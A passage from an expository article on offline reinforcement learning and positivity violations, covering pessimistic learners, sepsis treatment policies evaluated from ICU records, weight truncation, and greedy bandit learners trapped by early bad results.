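Missing coverage and function approximation (using a network in place of a table) therefore explain different parts of the failure. In the example with two states, missing coverage explains the whole failure, because the unlogged action has probability zero and the table has a separate entry for it. In the Atari experiments, the random moves gave every action some chance in every state the active agent reached, so the violation was practical rather than structural. With enough records, a table's estimates for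 rare actions would eventually be right, but a network's can stay wrong even with unlimited data because it generalises wrongly from common state-action pairs to rare ones.

Function approximation can also make value estimates diverge, even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the correct values exactly. Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in which this happens because the model cannot represent all the intermediate values that bootstrapping produces.

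In 2020, however, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues reported strong offline results on Atari games using records of all 200 million steps of an agent's training. Ostrovski and colleagues normally kept only the latest million steps, which they suspect explains their weaker results. When they kept more, the passive agent's performance held up longer but in most cases still fell well below the active agent's.

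### Restricting the choice to logged actions

A simple remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the log contains for that state. In the two-state example, the maximum is then 1, state 1 gets a value of 0.9, and the learned policy earns exactly 0.9.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this version of Q-learning finds the best policy that uses only logged pairs, if outcomes are not random and the log consists of complete sequences. From any state in the log, this policy does at least as well as the deployed one. It can do better by joining the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another.

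Their neural-network version, *batch-constrained Q-learning*, considers only actions similar to those in the data. It matched or beat the policy that supplied the data in every test. In one test, the data were 100,000 steps from an expert, but the researchers replaced its actions with random ones 30 percent of the time and added noise to the rest. The learned policy did much better than this noisy expert.

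### Pessimism

If outcomes are random, it isn't enough for an action to be in the log. An action that appears once, with a lucky result, can look better than one with a good average over thousands of records. *Pessimism* deals with rare and missing actions in the same way, by ranking each action by a *lower confidence bound*:

score = estimated reward − penalty for uncertainty

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an action's score is its average recorded reward minus a penalty of 1.5/√n, where n is the number of records of that action. The action's true average reward then falls below its score at most about 1 percent of the time. An action without records gets a score of 0, the lowest possible reward. Online learners often add the penalty instead of subtracting it, to encourage exploration.

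| Action | Records | Average reward | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.685 |
| B | 25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | unknown | 0 |

Action B has the best average, but a pessimistic learner chooses A. To see what this guarantees, let R be an action's true average reward and L its lower bound. If â is the chosen action and c is any other action, then

R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(c)

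The first inequality holds when the bounds are valid, and the second holds because â has the highest lower bound. The chosen action is therefore worse than c by at most R(c) − L(c), the amount by which the learner underestimates c. Errors in the estimates for other actions do not affect this limit. The learner in the table gets at least 0.685 whatever the true values of B and C. It cannot evaluate C, but it doesn't need to, because C's rewards cannot be negative and 0 is therefore a valid lower bound.

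For sequences of decisions, the learner calculates values backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at each step. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review penalties that shrink as a state-action pair appears more often in the data and as its outcomes vary less. With these penalties, the error in a fully predictable environment falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

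### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Without pessimism, a guarantee for a method like Q-learning requires the data to cover both the best policy and the one the algorithm ends up choosing. Nobody knows the chosen policy in advance, so early results assumed that the data covered every policy.

This assumption can be impossible to satisfy with a reasonable amount of data. Ten successive two-way decisions can lead to 1,024 different endings. The probabilities of these endings in the data add up to 1, so at least one ending has a probability of 1/1,024 or less. A policy that always reaches that ending has a coverage ratio of at least 1,024, whichever policy collected the data.

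Pessimism removes the need for the data to cover the other policies. Jiang and Xie bound how much worse the learned policy can be than any chosen comparison policy. With or without pessimism, the bound grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of records. C is the largest coverage ratio of any policy under consideration without pessimism, but only the comparison policy's largest ratio with it. If C is 4 rather than 1,024, the same guarantee needs 1/256 as many records.

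The guarantee holds for any comparison policy that the data cover, even if they don't cover the best policy. It also requires a model that can represent the correct values of all policies under consideration and, for the comparison policy, the intermediate values in the calculation.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) studies data with unmeasured confounding and corrects for it with an instrument, a variable that affects outcomes only through the action. One of its pessimistic methods, which estimates value functions, requires the data to identify only the value of the best policy. Another, which reweights the records, requires the data to identify the value of every policy.

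### Better policies outside the data

Now suppose the unlogged action in state 2 gives a reward of +10 instead of −10. The best policy would earn 0.9 × 10 = 9, but a pessimistic learner still takes the logged action and earns 0.9. The log is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use it to tell them apart. Compared with the logged action, the unlogged action would earn 8.1 more if its reward is +10 and 9.9 less if its reward is −10.

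Yin and colleagues include this loss in their guarantee as an *off-support gap*, which depends on how likely the best policy is to leave the data and how early it does so. The rest of the error shrinks as the log grows, but the gap remains even with infinitely many records. Their example is a mediocre doctor who always gives certain patients the same treatment. A pessimistic learner could improve on the doctor's other decisions but would never discover a better treatment for those patients.

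Pessimism is also less suitable if the learner can collect more data later. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study a learner that starts with an old dataset, possibly from a slightly different environment, and then acts online. Their algorithm keeps one estimate from the new data and another from all the data, and relies on whichever is more certain. The old data help if they have good coverage and the two environments are similar, and the poorer the coverage, the more similar the environments have to be. The analysis and simulations suggest that the learner should extract as much information as possible from the old data instead of treating them pessimistically.

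### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic learner can do well even when the rewards in its data are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard test datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On many datasets, the agents did better than the policy that collected the data, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

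The penalty for leaving the data is part of the explanation. Suppose the negated rewards average −0.5 per step and the learner assigns −1 per step to everything outside the data. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the data indefinitely is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, and leaving at once is worth −10. The learner therefore stays, even though the rewards provide no useful guidance. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*.

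The other part is a bias in the data. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so the longest episodes are usually the ones in which it moved well. Before training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the final transitions from these datasets, so a fall takes the robot to states the data doesn't cover. An agent can stay within the data for long only by keeping the robot upright, which is most of what good performance requires in these datasets.

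Without this bias, the effect largely disappeared. In HalfCheetah, another simulated robot task, episodes always last 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that supplied the data. Agents trained on wrong rewards also did worse than agents with the true rewards on datasets that mixed many policies, because an agent can stay within such data by behaving in many ways, some of them bad. One of the five algorithms failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking robot.

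A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training the algorithm on wrong rewards, to measure how much of the score comes from the data's bias. They warn that this bias can also work against the user, so even correct rewards may not produce the desired behaviour. Wider coverage raises the performance a learner can reach with correct rewards, but it can also make wrong rewards more harmful.

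### Policies that sometimes leave the data

The coverage ratio is infinite whether a policy leaves the data in every episode or in one episode out of a thousand. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves a bound that distinguishes these cases. The bound applies to a learned model that predicts what follows each action, and it assumes that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1.

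Let η be the model's excess prediction error on the deployed policy's data compared with an ideal predictor, in bits per episode. For any threshold c of at least 1, let δ(c) be the probability that the target policy enters a pair with a coverage ratio above c at some point in an episode. (The ratios here are for whole histories, not just current states.) The model's estimate of the policy's value then differs from the ideal predictor's by at most

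δ(c) + √(½ · ln 2 · c · η)

Suppose that η is 0.001 and that the policy has a 3 percent chance of entering a pair with a ratio above 20. The bound is 0.03 + 0.083, or about 0.11, even if some of those pairs never appear in the data and have an infinite ratio. If η falls to 0.00001, the second term falls to 0.008, but the first stays at 0.03. A higher threshold lowers the first term and raises the second, so we can choose the threshold that gives the smallest sum.

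The proof uses an imaginary environment that follows the ideal predictor until the policy enters a poorly covered pair and follows the learned model from then on. It differs from the ideal predictor only if the policy enters such a pair during the episode, which happens with probability δ(c). It differs from the learned model only before that point, where coverage ratios are at most c and the expected prediction error is therefore at most cη. A standard inequality turns this error into the square-root term. An episode counts only once in δ(c), however many steps the policy spends in poorly covered pairs.

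The bound is more useful for understanding where a model can fail than for certifying a particular policy, because δ(c) depends on the true environment and we may not be able to determine it from an arbitrary finite dataset. To bound the loss from choosing a policy with the model, we must add the errors for the chosen policy and the best policy.

In an example from Suwandi, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and a second action gives the same reward with probability 0.9. The deployed policy always takes the safe action. A model can predict this policy's data perfectly and still put the second action's chance of reward at 0.1, because training does not constrain predictions for state-action pairs that never occur in the data. A planner that uses this model chooses the safe action and earns 0.4 less reward per episode on average than the best policy. The data it collects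 continue to match the model's predictions.

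## Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Doctors cannot let an algorithm experiment on critically ill patients, so researchers use records of past patients to train algorithms that recommend treatments. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) report in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* that sepsis accounts for 6 percent of hospital stays and 35 percent of deaths in hospital in the United States, and that experts still disagree about the best treatment. Doctors repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. They often choose different doses, so the records allow some comparisons. But they treat most of the sickest patients aggressively, so the records contain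 few examples of such patients receiving milder treatment.

### Sepsis as a reinforcement learning problem

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the best-known policy of this kind, the "AI Clinician", and claimed that it had learned optimal treatment strategies for sepsis. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, Komorowski's team grouped patients' measurements into clusters, used the clusters as states and defined 25 actions. The team then computed the best action for each state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final outcomes.

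In the same year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski, examined how far anyone can trust such policies in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained their own policies on a very similar problem rather than testing the AI Clinician itself. They used records of 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital.

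For every four hours of a stay, the data contain 47 features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the two treatments has five levels: none, and four ranges that each contain a quarter of the doses doctors gave. This makes 5 × 5 = 25 actions. The reward is zero until the end of the stay, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

This set-up is still standard. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which use four-hour steps. Researchers also continue to report large gains. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimated mortality 19.6 percent below that of the best competing method. This figure is estimated from past records because no patient received treatment under the policy.

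How measurements are grouped into states can change the learned policy a great deal. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the measurements into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated the procedure four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 percent.

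Coarse states can also hide a positivity violation. If a cluster contains both moderately and severely ill patients, it may include treated and untreated patients even though every severely ill patient received treatment. The cluster then appears to satisfy positivity, but comparing its treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of treatment with the effect of severity.

### Effective sample size

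In inverse probability weighting, a patient's weight w is the product of the ratios π(a | s) / b(a | s) over all decisions. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, a single departure from it makes the patient's weight zero. The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 patients all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 199² / (10,000 + 99), or about 3.9. The weighted average is then roughly as precise as an ordinary average over four patients.

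Let ρ be the ratio at one decision. If these ratios are independent and similarly distributed, n patients with T decisions each have an effective sample size of about

n / (E[ρ²])ᵀ

where the average is over the doctors' choices. Suppose that doctors choose the recommended treatment 70 percent of the time. Then ρ is 1/0.7 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so E[ρ²] is also 1/0.7. The usable fraction is 0.7ᵀ, which is 24 percent after 4 decisions and 1 percent after 13. A group of 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each would leave about 37, although the doctors mostly agreed with the policy at every step.

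The real figures are similar. Gottesman and colleagues held back 3,855 patients to evaluate their learned policy and found that, on average, only 25 had a weight above zero. They report this count as the effective sample size, though the formula gives a smaller number unless the weights are equal. These 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay offers fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment left only 167 usable patients.

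With so few patients, the estimates were unreliable. Plain weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A model fitted to the records gave more stable but implausibly high values. Its estimate for the learned policy was about 70. With rewards discounted by 5 percent per interval, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and saving every patient without shortening the stays would have been worth about 50.

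Dividing records into shorter time steps can make the problem worse. Sun and Tang divided the same 18,377 stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. In one group of policies, those they selected had effective sample sizes of 306 to 341 on test data with eight-hour steps, but only 26 to 50 with one-hour steps. Shorter steps describe the patient's condition more accurately, but they also add decisions at which the doctor and the policy can disagree.

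Sun and Tang also found that the candidate policies with the highest estimated values tended to have the smallest effective samples. Some scored close to 100, which on the study's scale means almost everyone survives, while the doctors scored 94. Choosing the highest-scoring policy would therefore favor policies with little evidence behind them. To avoid this, Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before comparing scores.

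The problem also arises outside sepsis. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that sets the dose of a sedative every six hours. Its effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions at a hospital in Seoul and 8 out of 274 at one in Salzburg. The Seoul patients had about 17 decisions each, compared with about 7 in Salzburg, which probably explains part of the difference.

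On the Seoul data, the two evaluation methods ranked the policies in opposite orders. A neural network trained to predict returns estimated a return of 0.39 for the learned policy and −0.05 for the doctors. Weighting estimated −0.48 for the learned policy and 0.28 for the doctors, and its 95 percent confidence interval for the learned policy ran from −3.2 to 1.2. On the Salzburg data, both methods estimated a higher return for the learned policy, but the interval from weighting extended to 2.7, above the maximum possible return of 1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effective sample sizes are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty. They had trained it with a pessimistic algorithm, so pessimism during learning does not ensure that a policy stays close enough to the doctors' for reliable evaluation.

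### Why never treating can look best

In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all others, including the doctors'. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and that each patient needs a single decision:

| Patients | Doctors treat | Die if treated | Die if untreated |
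|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | half | 5% | 5% |
| 500 severe | all | 40% | 80% |

Under the doctors' policy, 22.5 percent of patients die. If nobody received treatment, 42.5 percent would die. But the only untreated patients in the records are 250 mild cases, each with a weight of 2, and their weighted average mortality is 5 percent. Withholding treatment from everyone therefore appears to reduce deaths by more than three quarters, although it would nearly double them.

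The problem can be detected here from the average weight, which is only 500 / 1,000 = 0.5 instead of about 1. It can't be detected from the effective sample size, which is 250 because the 250 untreated patients all have the same weight. That is ten times the figure for Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy.

Now suppose doctors leave 1 in 1,000 severely ill patients untreated, so the violation is practical rather than structural. The records still have a 61 percent chance of containing no such patient, in which case the estimate stays near 5 percent. If they contain exactly one, that patient has a weight of 1,000, twice the combined weight of the 250 mild cases. The estimate is then about 68 percent if the patient died and 2 percent if the patient survived. A much larger dataset would bring the estimate close to the true 42.5 percent.

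Learned policies can also undertreat the sickest patients for a different reason. Gottesman and colleagues' algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure. Most such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died. The algorithm had almost no examples of severely ill patients who went untreated, so its estimate of how they would fare could have contained the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues found in simulated robots.

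Nanayakkara and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite policy for sepsis. Their algorithm consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas doctors gave them about 40 percent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers note that some families had decided with the doctor to end extraordinary measures, and that the training data do not record these decisions. The two studies used different states, actions and rewards, so neither refutes the other. But where the records contain few alternatives, these choices can determine what a policy recommends.

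### Evaluation by agreement with doctors

Some researchers avoid weighting and plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The plot is usually U-shaped. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, they conclude that following the policy saves lives.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy, for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose whichever policy the researchers test. The way the researchers divided doses into levels added to the effect. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so all but the highest level are close to zero on the scale of the plot. For most patients,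 the difference from the recommended dose is therefore almost the same as the dose itself.

This method is nevertheless common. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time. Of the 26 reinforcement learning studies with real patient data, 13 used the U-shaped plot, and nine of those reported no other evaluation.

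Of the 79 studies, 54 (68 percent) neither mentioned positivity nor reported a check for violations. Five mentioned it without a check, and 20 reported a check. Only seven studies mentioned or checked all three conditions: consistency, no unmeasured confounding and positivity. Reinforcement learning studies left the conditions unmentioned more often than studies that used methods from causal inference. These figures measure reporting, so a study that omits positivity may still have adequate data. Of the 20 studies that reported a check, 11 never used the word "positivity". But readers of the 54 studies with neither a mention nor a check cannot tell how many patients support the result.

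### Truncating the weights

A common response to extreme weights is *truncation*, which 11 of the 43 weighting studies in the review by Smit and colleagues used. In 1–99 truncation, for example, the analyst lowers weights above the 99th percentile to that percentile and raises weights below the 1st percentile to that one. The estimate then varies less from sample to sample, but the patients whose weights are lowered are often the only ones who received an unusual treatment for their condition.

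Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, tested truncation on simulated HIV patients, for whom the true effect of treatment is known. In one scenario with 500 patients, 90 percent are certain to start treatment if a check-up shows an immune-cell count below 400. The other 10 percent may remain untreated at that point. The results are averages over 1,000 simulated datasets. The true immediate effect of treatment is to lower the log odds of death by 1.5, which reduces the odds by 78 percent.

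| Truncation | Average estimate | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1–99 | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5–95 | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

Mild truncation reduced the overall error. The stricter 5–95 version gave the least variable estimates, so an analyst who looks only at the standard error would choose it, even though it was the worst of the three. Its estimates were far from the truth, since a value of −0.27 corresponds to only 24 percent lower odds of death.

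In the most severe scenarios, patients who never received treatment even appeared to survive better than those who always did, and truncation made this error larger. Untreated patients in poor health show how dangerous it is to go without treatment, but they are rare and therefore have the largest weights, which truncation reduces most.

Larger simulated samples reduced the errors but did not remove them. Part of the remaining error may arise because the modelled treatment probability changes smoothly with the immune-cell count, whereas the simulated probability jumps at the threshold. When violations were only mild, the estimates were better without truncation. Spreafico recommends repeating the analysis with several truncation limits. Analysts should also check at every time point whether the weighted groups are similar and whether the average weight is close to 1, because a violation may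 appear only late in treatment.

### Recommending only where doctors differ

Another approach is to limit the question to decisions for which the records contain enough evidence. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied patients with dangerously low blood pressure. They looked for groups of similar patients who had received different treatments and counted a treatment as an option only if at least 20 similar patients had received it. This reduced 102,844 time points to 19 *decision regions*. The learned policy makes recommendations only in these regions and follows the doctors' usual practice everywhere else.

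The researchers trained three policies, each with a different reward. Their effective sample sizes ranged from 705 to 785, on a scale where the doctors' own policy has 1,000. This improvement is partly due to restricting the policies to familiar treatments. Each patient's record also contains fewer decisions, because consecutive hours in the same region count as one decision, and there are only four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The researchers also capped the weights at the 95th percentile, which raises the effective sample size but can introduce the kind of bias that Spreafico found.

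All three policies had better estimated outcomes than current practice, but they don't specify doses or apply outside the 19 regions. They also can't reveal a treatment that doctors hardly ever use. Gottesman and colleagues consider this limit reasonable. They recommend using records to find out which of doctors' existing decisions worked best, rather than to search for a treatment nobody has tried.

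Better coverage does not solve confounding. If doctors treat apparently similar patients differently, they may be responding to something that the data leave out. Zhang and colleagues read the clinical notes for 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the learned policy and found general plans but no reasons for specific treatments. Two of their three policies recommend no treatment in the two regions with the most severe cases. Doctors were divided over how to treat these patients, so the records contain alternatives. The researchers suggest that little may help these patients at this stage and call for further investigation.

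Researchers can also improve coverage by reducing the number of actions, as Nanayakkara and colleagues did by using nine instead of 25. But a small set of actions can distort the policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let their algorithm decide only about intubation (inserting a breathing tube), it recommended this noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

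### Changing probabilities and doses

Instead of prescribing a fixed treatment, a policy can multiply the doctors' odds of treatment by a factor δ, as in Edward Kennedy's *incremental* policies. If doctors treat a certain kind of patient with probability p, the new probability is

δp / (δp + 1 − p)

With δ = 2, a probability of 20 percent becomes 33 percent. The weight for a single decision is always between 1/2 and 2. At p = 20 percent, E[ρ²] is about 1.11, so each decision reduces the effective sample size by about 10 percent. After 13 such decisions, 3,855 patients would give an effective sample size of about 980, compared with 37 for the fixed policy that doctors followed 70 percent of the time.

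*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) lets δ differ from patient to patient and searches for the values with the best estimated outcome. The method covers only a single decision. It can show whether doctors should use a treatment more often, but not whether they should extend it to a group that never receives it, because multiplying odds of zero by δ still gives zero.

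A *modified treatment policy* changes the dose each patient would otherwise have received, for example by reducing it by 20 percent. Such a policy stays closer to the data than giving everyone the same fixed dose, but it can still result in doses that no similar patient received. If doctors always give certain patients at least 1,000 ml of fluid, a 20 percent reduction would give some of them 800 ml.

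One solution is to reduce the dose only where the lower dose occurs in the data. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, object that this evaluates a different policy from the one of interest. They keep the original policy, estimate its effect where the data are adequate, and bound its effect elsewhere using a smoothness assumption like that of Khan and colleagues.

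The original question then remains, but the range of possible answers may be too wide to support a decision. Koo and colleagues applied their method to data on pesticide exposure and high blood pressure in mothers. Under methods that assume positivity, lower exposure to some mixtures had appeared protective. That conclusion no longer held when they allowed outcomes to vary modestly outside the well-covered region.

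## A greedy learner with two options: how online learning can stop its own evidence

An algorithm trained on hospital records cannot try a treatment that the doctors never gave. An online learner chooses its own actions, so it could in principle collect the data it lacks. Whether it does depends on its rule for choosing, and many rules favour the options that have done best so far. Such a learner can start with a chance of taking every action and, after a few unlucky results, never take one of them again.

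### One bad first try

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a simple example with one state and two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.75. The learner sees only the reward of the option it chooses. Researchers call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine.

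A *greedy* learner tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the first try of B gives a reward of 0. The averages are then 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the learner chooses A. It receives 0.5, which leaves both averages unchanged, so it chooses A again in every later round.

Each round with A yields 0.25 less reward on average than a round with B. *Regret* is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Over T rounds, the failed first tries alone cause an expected regret of about 1/4 × 1/4 × T = T/16, or 625 over 10,000 rounds.

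The full figure is higher, because B can also fail after a good start. If its first three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, its average is 1/3 and the learner drops it. If the learner chooses B whenever the averages are equal, it abandons B as soon as B's zeros outnumber its ones. This eventually happens with probability 1/3, so the expected regret is about T/12, or 833 over 10,000 rounds. If the learner chooses A in a tie, the probability rises to 1/2. With ties going to B, about 97 percent of the learners that abandon B do so within its first seven tries.

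A longer trial period reduces the risk without removing it. A learner that starts with ten tries of each option still abandons B about 4.6 percent of the time. Its expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching a little under 120 after 10,000 rounds.

### Why the mistake lasts

Once the learner chooses only A, every reward exactly matches its estimate for A, so checking its predictions against the rewards would reveal no errors. These later records provide no evidence about B because they are equally likely whether B's rewards average 0.75 or are always 0. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the treatment that nobody received.

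The learner's own choices cause this violation. Before the first round, B has a positive probability of being chosen in any later round, but after a bad start that probability is zero. Pooling the logs of a thousand independent learners would therefore reveal that B is better, since about two thirds of them would still be choosing it, but a learner with only its own log cannot discover this.

*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2022) describes the problem more generally. Suppose one option has a known, fixed reward and the choice depends only on the learner's current beliefs. Choosing the fixed option teaches the learner nothing, so its beliefs don't change and it keeps choosing that option. This can happen even with the *knowledge gradient*, a rule that gives each option extra credit for how much one more observation would improve later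 choices. If the credit is too small to change the decision, it stays too small because the learner's beliefs stay the same.

The same failure can occur when neither option has a fixed reward. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) mentions a case in which both options give a reward of either 0 or 1. If the better option returns 0 on its first try and the worse option returns 1, the worse option's average stays above zero however many 0s follow, so the greedy learner never tries the better option again.

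The learner does correct mistakes in the opposite direction. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 with probability only 1/4, but the first try succeeds. The learner then keeps choosing B until the zeros outnumber the ones, which takes four more tries on average, and returns to A. Online learning therefore removes the kind of error that ruined offline Q-learning, where an untried action looked too good, but not the error of an action that looks too bad.

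### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation theorists call this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. They proposed that learning from experience can produce this behaviour even without the traits usually used to explain it, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

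Suppose B now pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both options pay 0.5 on average. The greedy learner has no preference between safe and risky rewards. Even so, B's zeros are certain to outnumber its ones at some point, and in 92 percent of cases this happens within the first 100 tries of B. An observer would see almost every learner end up with the safe option and might conclude that they dislike risk.

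The effect also biases value estimates downward. In the original example, B is worth 0.75, but the final estimates of many independent learners average about 0.53, because those that abandoned B keep their low estimates.

Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias remains even when the learner doesn't avoid an option completely but only chooses it less often after a bad result. If the learner overestimates an option, it collects many new observations that correct the estimate, but if it underestimates the option, it collects few. Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule underestimate an option's average reward.

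### Learning traps without bad luck

Rich and Gureckis (2015) write in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that earlier research generally attributed the hot stove effect to experience with a single option whose rewards are random. In *The limits of learning* (2018), they study a wider class of *learning traps*, stable false beliefs that survive extensive experience. One arises from the way people generalise.

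In the experiment described in slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), participants repeatedly decided whether to open a package. Opening a package that was both blue and square gave a reward of −1, opening any other package gave 1, and leaving a package closed gave 0. The rewards were not random, so a loss was never due to bad luck.

One group saw the outcomes only of packages they opened. Most of their choices suggested that they paid attention to only one feature, such as colour. Another group saw the outcomes of all packages, opened or not, and paid attention to both features. Participants were also asked at the end what they had paid attention to.

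Someone who decides to avoid everything blue never opens a blue round package and so never learns that it is safe. Every package they open pays 1, so the rule seems to work perfectly. If the four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, the rule earns 0.5 per package on average, whereas the correct rule earns 0.75. Opening every package would also earn 0.5, but it would reveal that blue round packages are safe.

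Children seem to fall into such traps less often. Liquin and Gopnik gave children and adults a similar task in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*. In three studies, preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better. Exploring can lead to a lower score than avoiding in this kind of task, so learners who learn more don't necessarily score higher.

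### Decoys

A learner often knows something about how the rewards of different options are related. Suppose it knows that the average rewards of A and B add up to 1.25. Once it learns that A's average is 0.5, it can infer that B's is 0.75, and the greedy rule switches to B without first having to try B again. Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when such knowledge is enough to keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on a worse option.

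Their answer depends on whether the problem has a *decoy*. A decoy is a false description of the rewards that the learner considers possible and that meets two conditions:

- the option it ranks first is really inferior to another one;
- it gives the correct average reward for that option.

In the original example, the belief that A's average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.2 is a decoy. A learner with this belief will choose A and receive exactly the average reward it expects. A learner that also knows the two averages add up to 1.25 can rule this decoy out.

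In a less obvious example with four options, a gardener decides whether to water a plot and whether to fertilise it. Let w be 1 if she waters and −1 if she does not, and define f likewise for fertiliser. Her harvest, measured from some baseline, averages 0.6w + 0.2f. Doing both is best and yields 0.8, while watering alone yields 0.4. She knows the formula is linear but does not know its two coefficients.

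A decoy for this problem is 0.2w − 0.2f, which implies that fertiliser does harm. Under this formula, watering alone is best and yields 0.4, which is its true yield. If her first few harvests happen to fit the decoy, she will water without fertilising every year, and the later harvests will match her formula.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a problem has no decoy, a greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the problem has a decoy, a greedy learner that starts by trying each option once has a positive probability of then choosing the option that is best under the decoy forever, so its expected regret grows linearly.

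The proof of the second part combines two events that together keep the learner on the wrong option. In the first, the initial tries of all the other options happen to match the decoy's predictions. In the second, the running average of the option that is best under the decoy stays close to its true value from then on. Both events have positive probability, and they are independent because they involve different options.

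This probability can be very small, and the theorem's lower bound on it falls exponentially as the number of options grows. The complete result requires a finite list of possible reward descriptions. For infinite lists, there is a partial version that leaves some borderline cases open.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where rewards are linear in an option's features (as in the gardener's case), where rewards follow a polynomial, or where similar options have similar rewards. This last assumption, smoothness, can narrow the range of possible values for an untried option, but a greedy learner may still have no reason to try it. Problems without decoys are easy for almost any sensible rule, so greedy choice has no special merit there.

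### People who learn from one another

A group can behave like a greedy learner even if nobody designed it that way. Suppose customers of an online platform see all earlier reviews, and each buys one product. Trying an unpopular product mainly benefits later customers, so each customer picks whatever looks best, as a greedy learner would.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether it helps if each person makes several decisions. People then have a reason to explore, because they can use what they learn in their own later decisions. If many people each explore a little, that could be enough exploration for the group.

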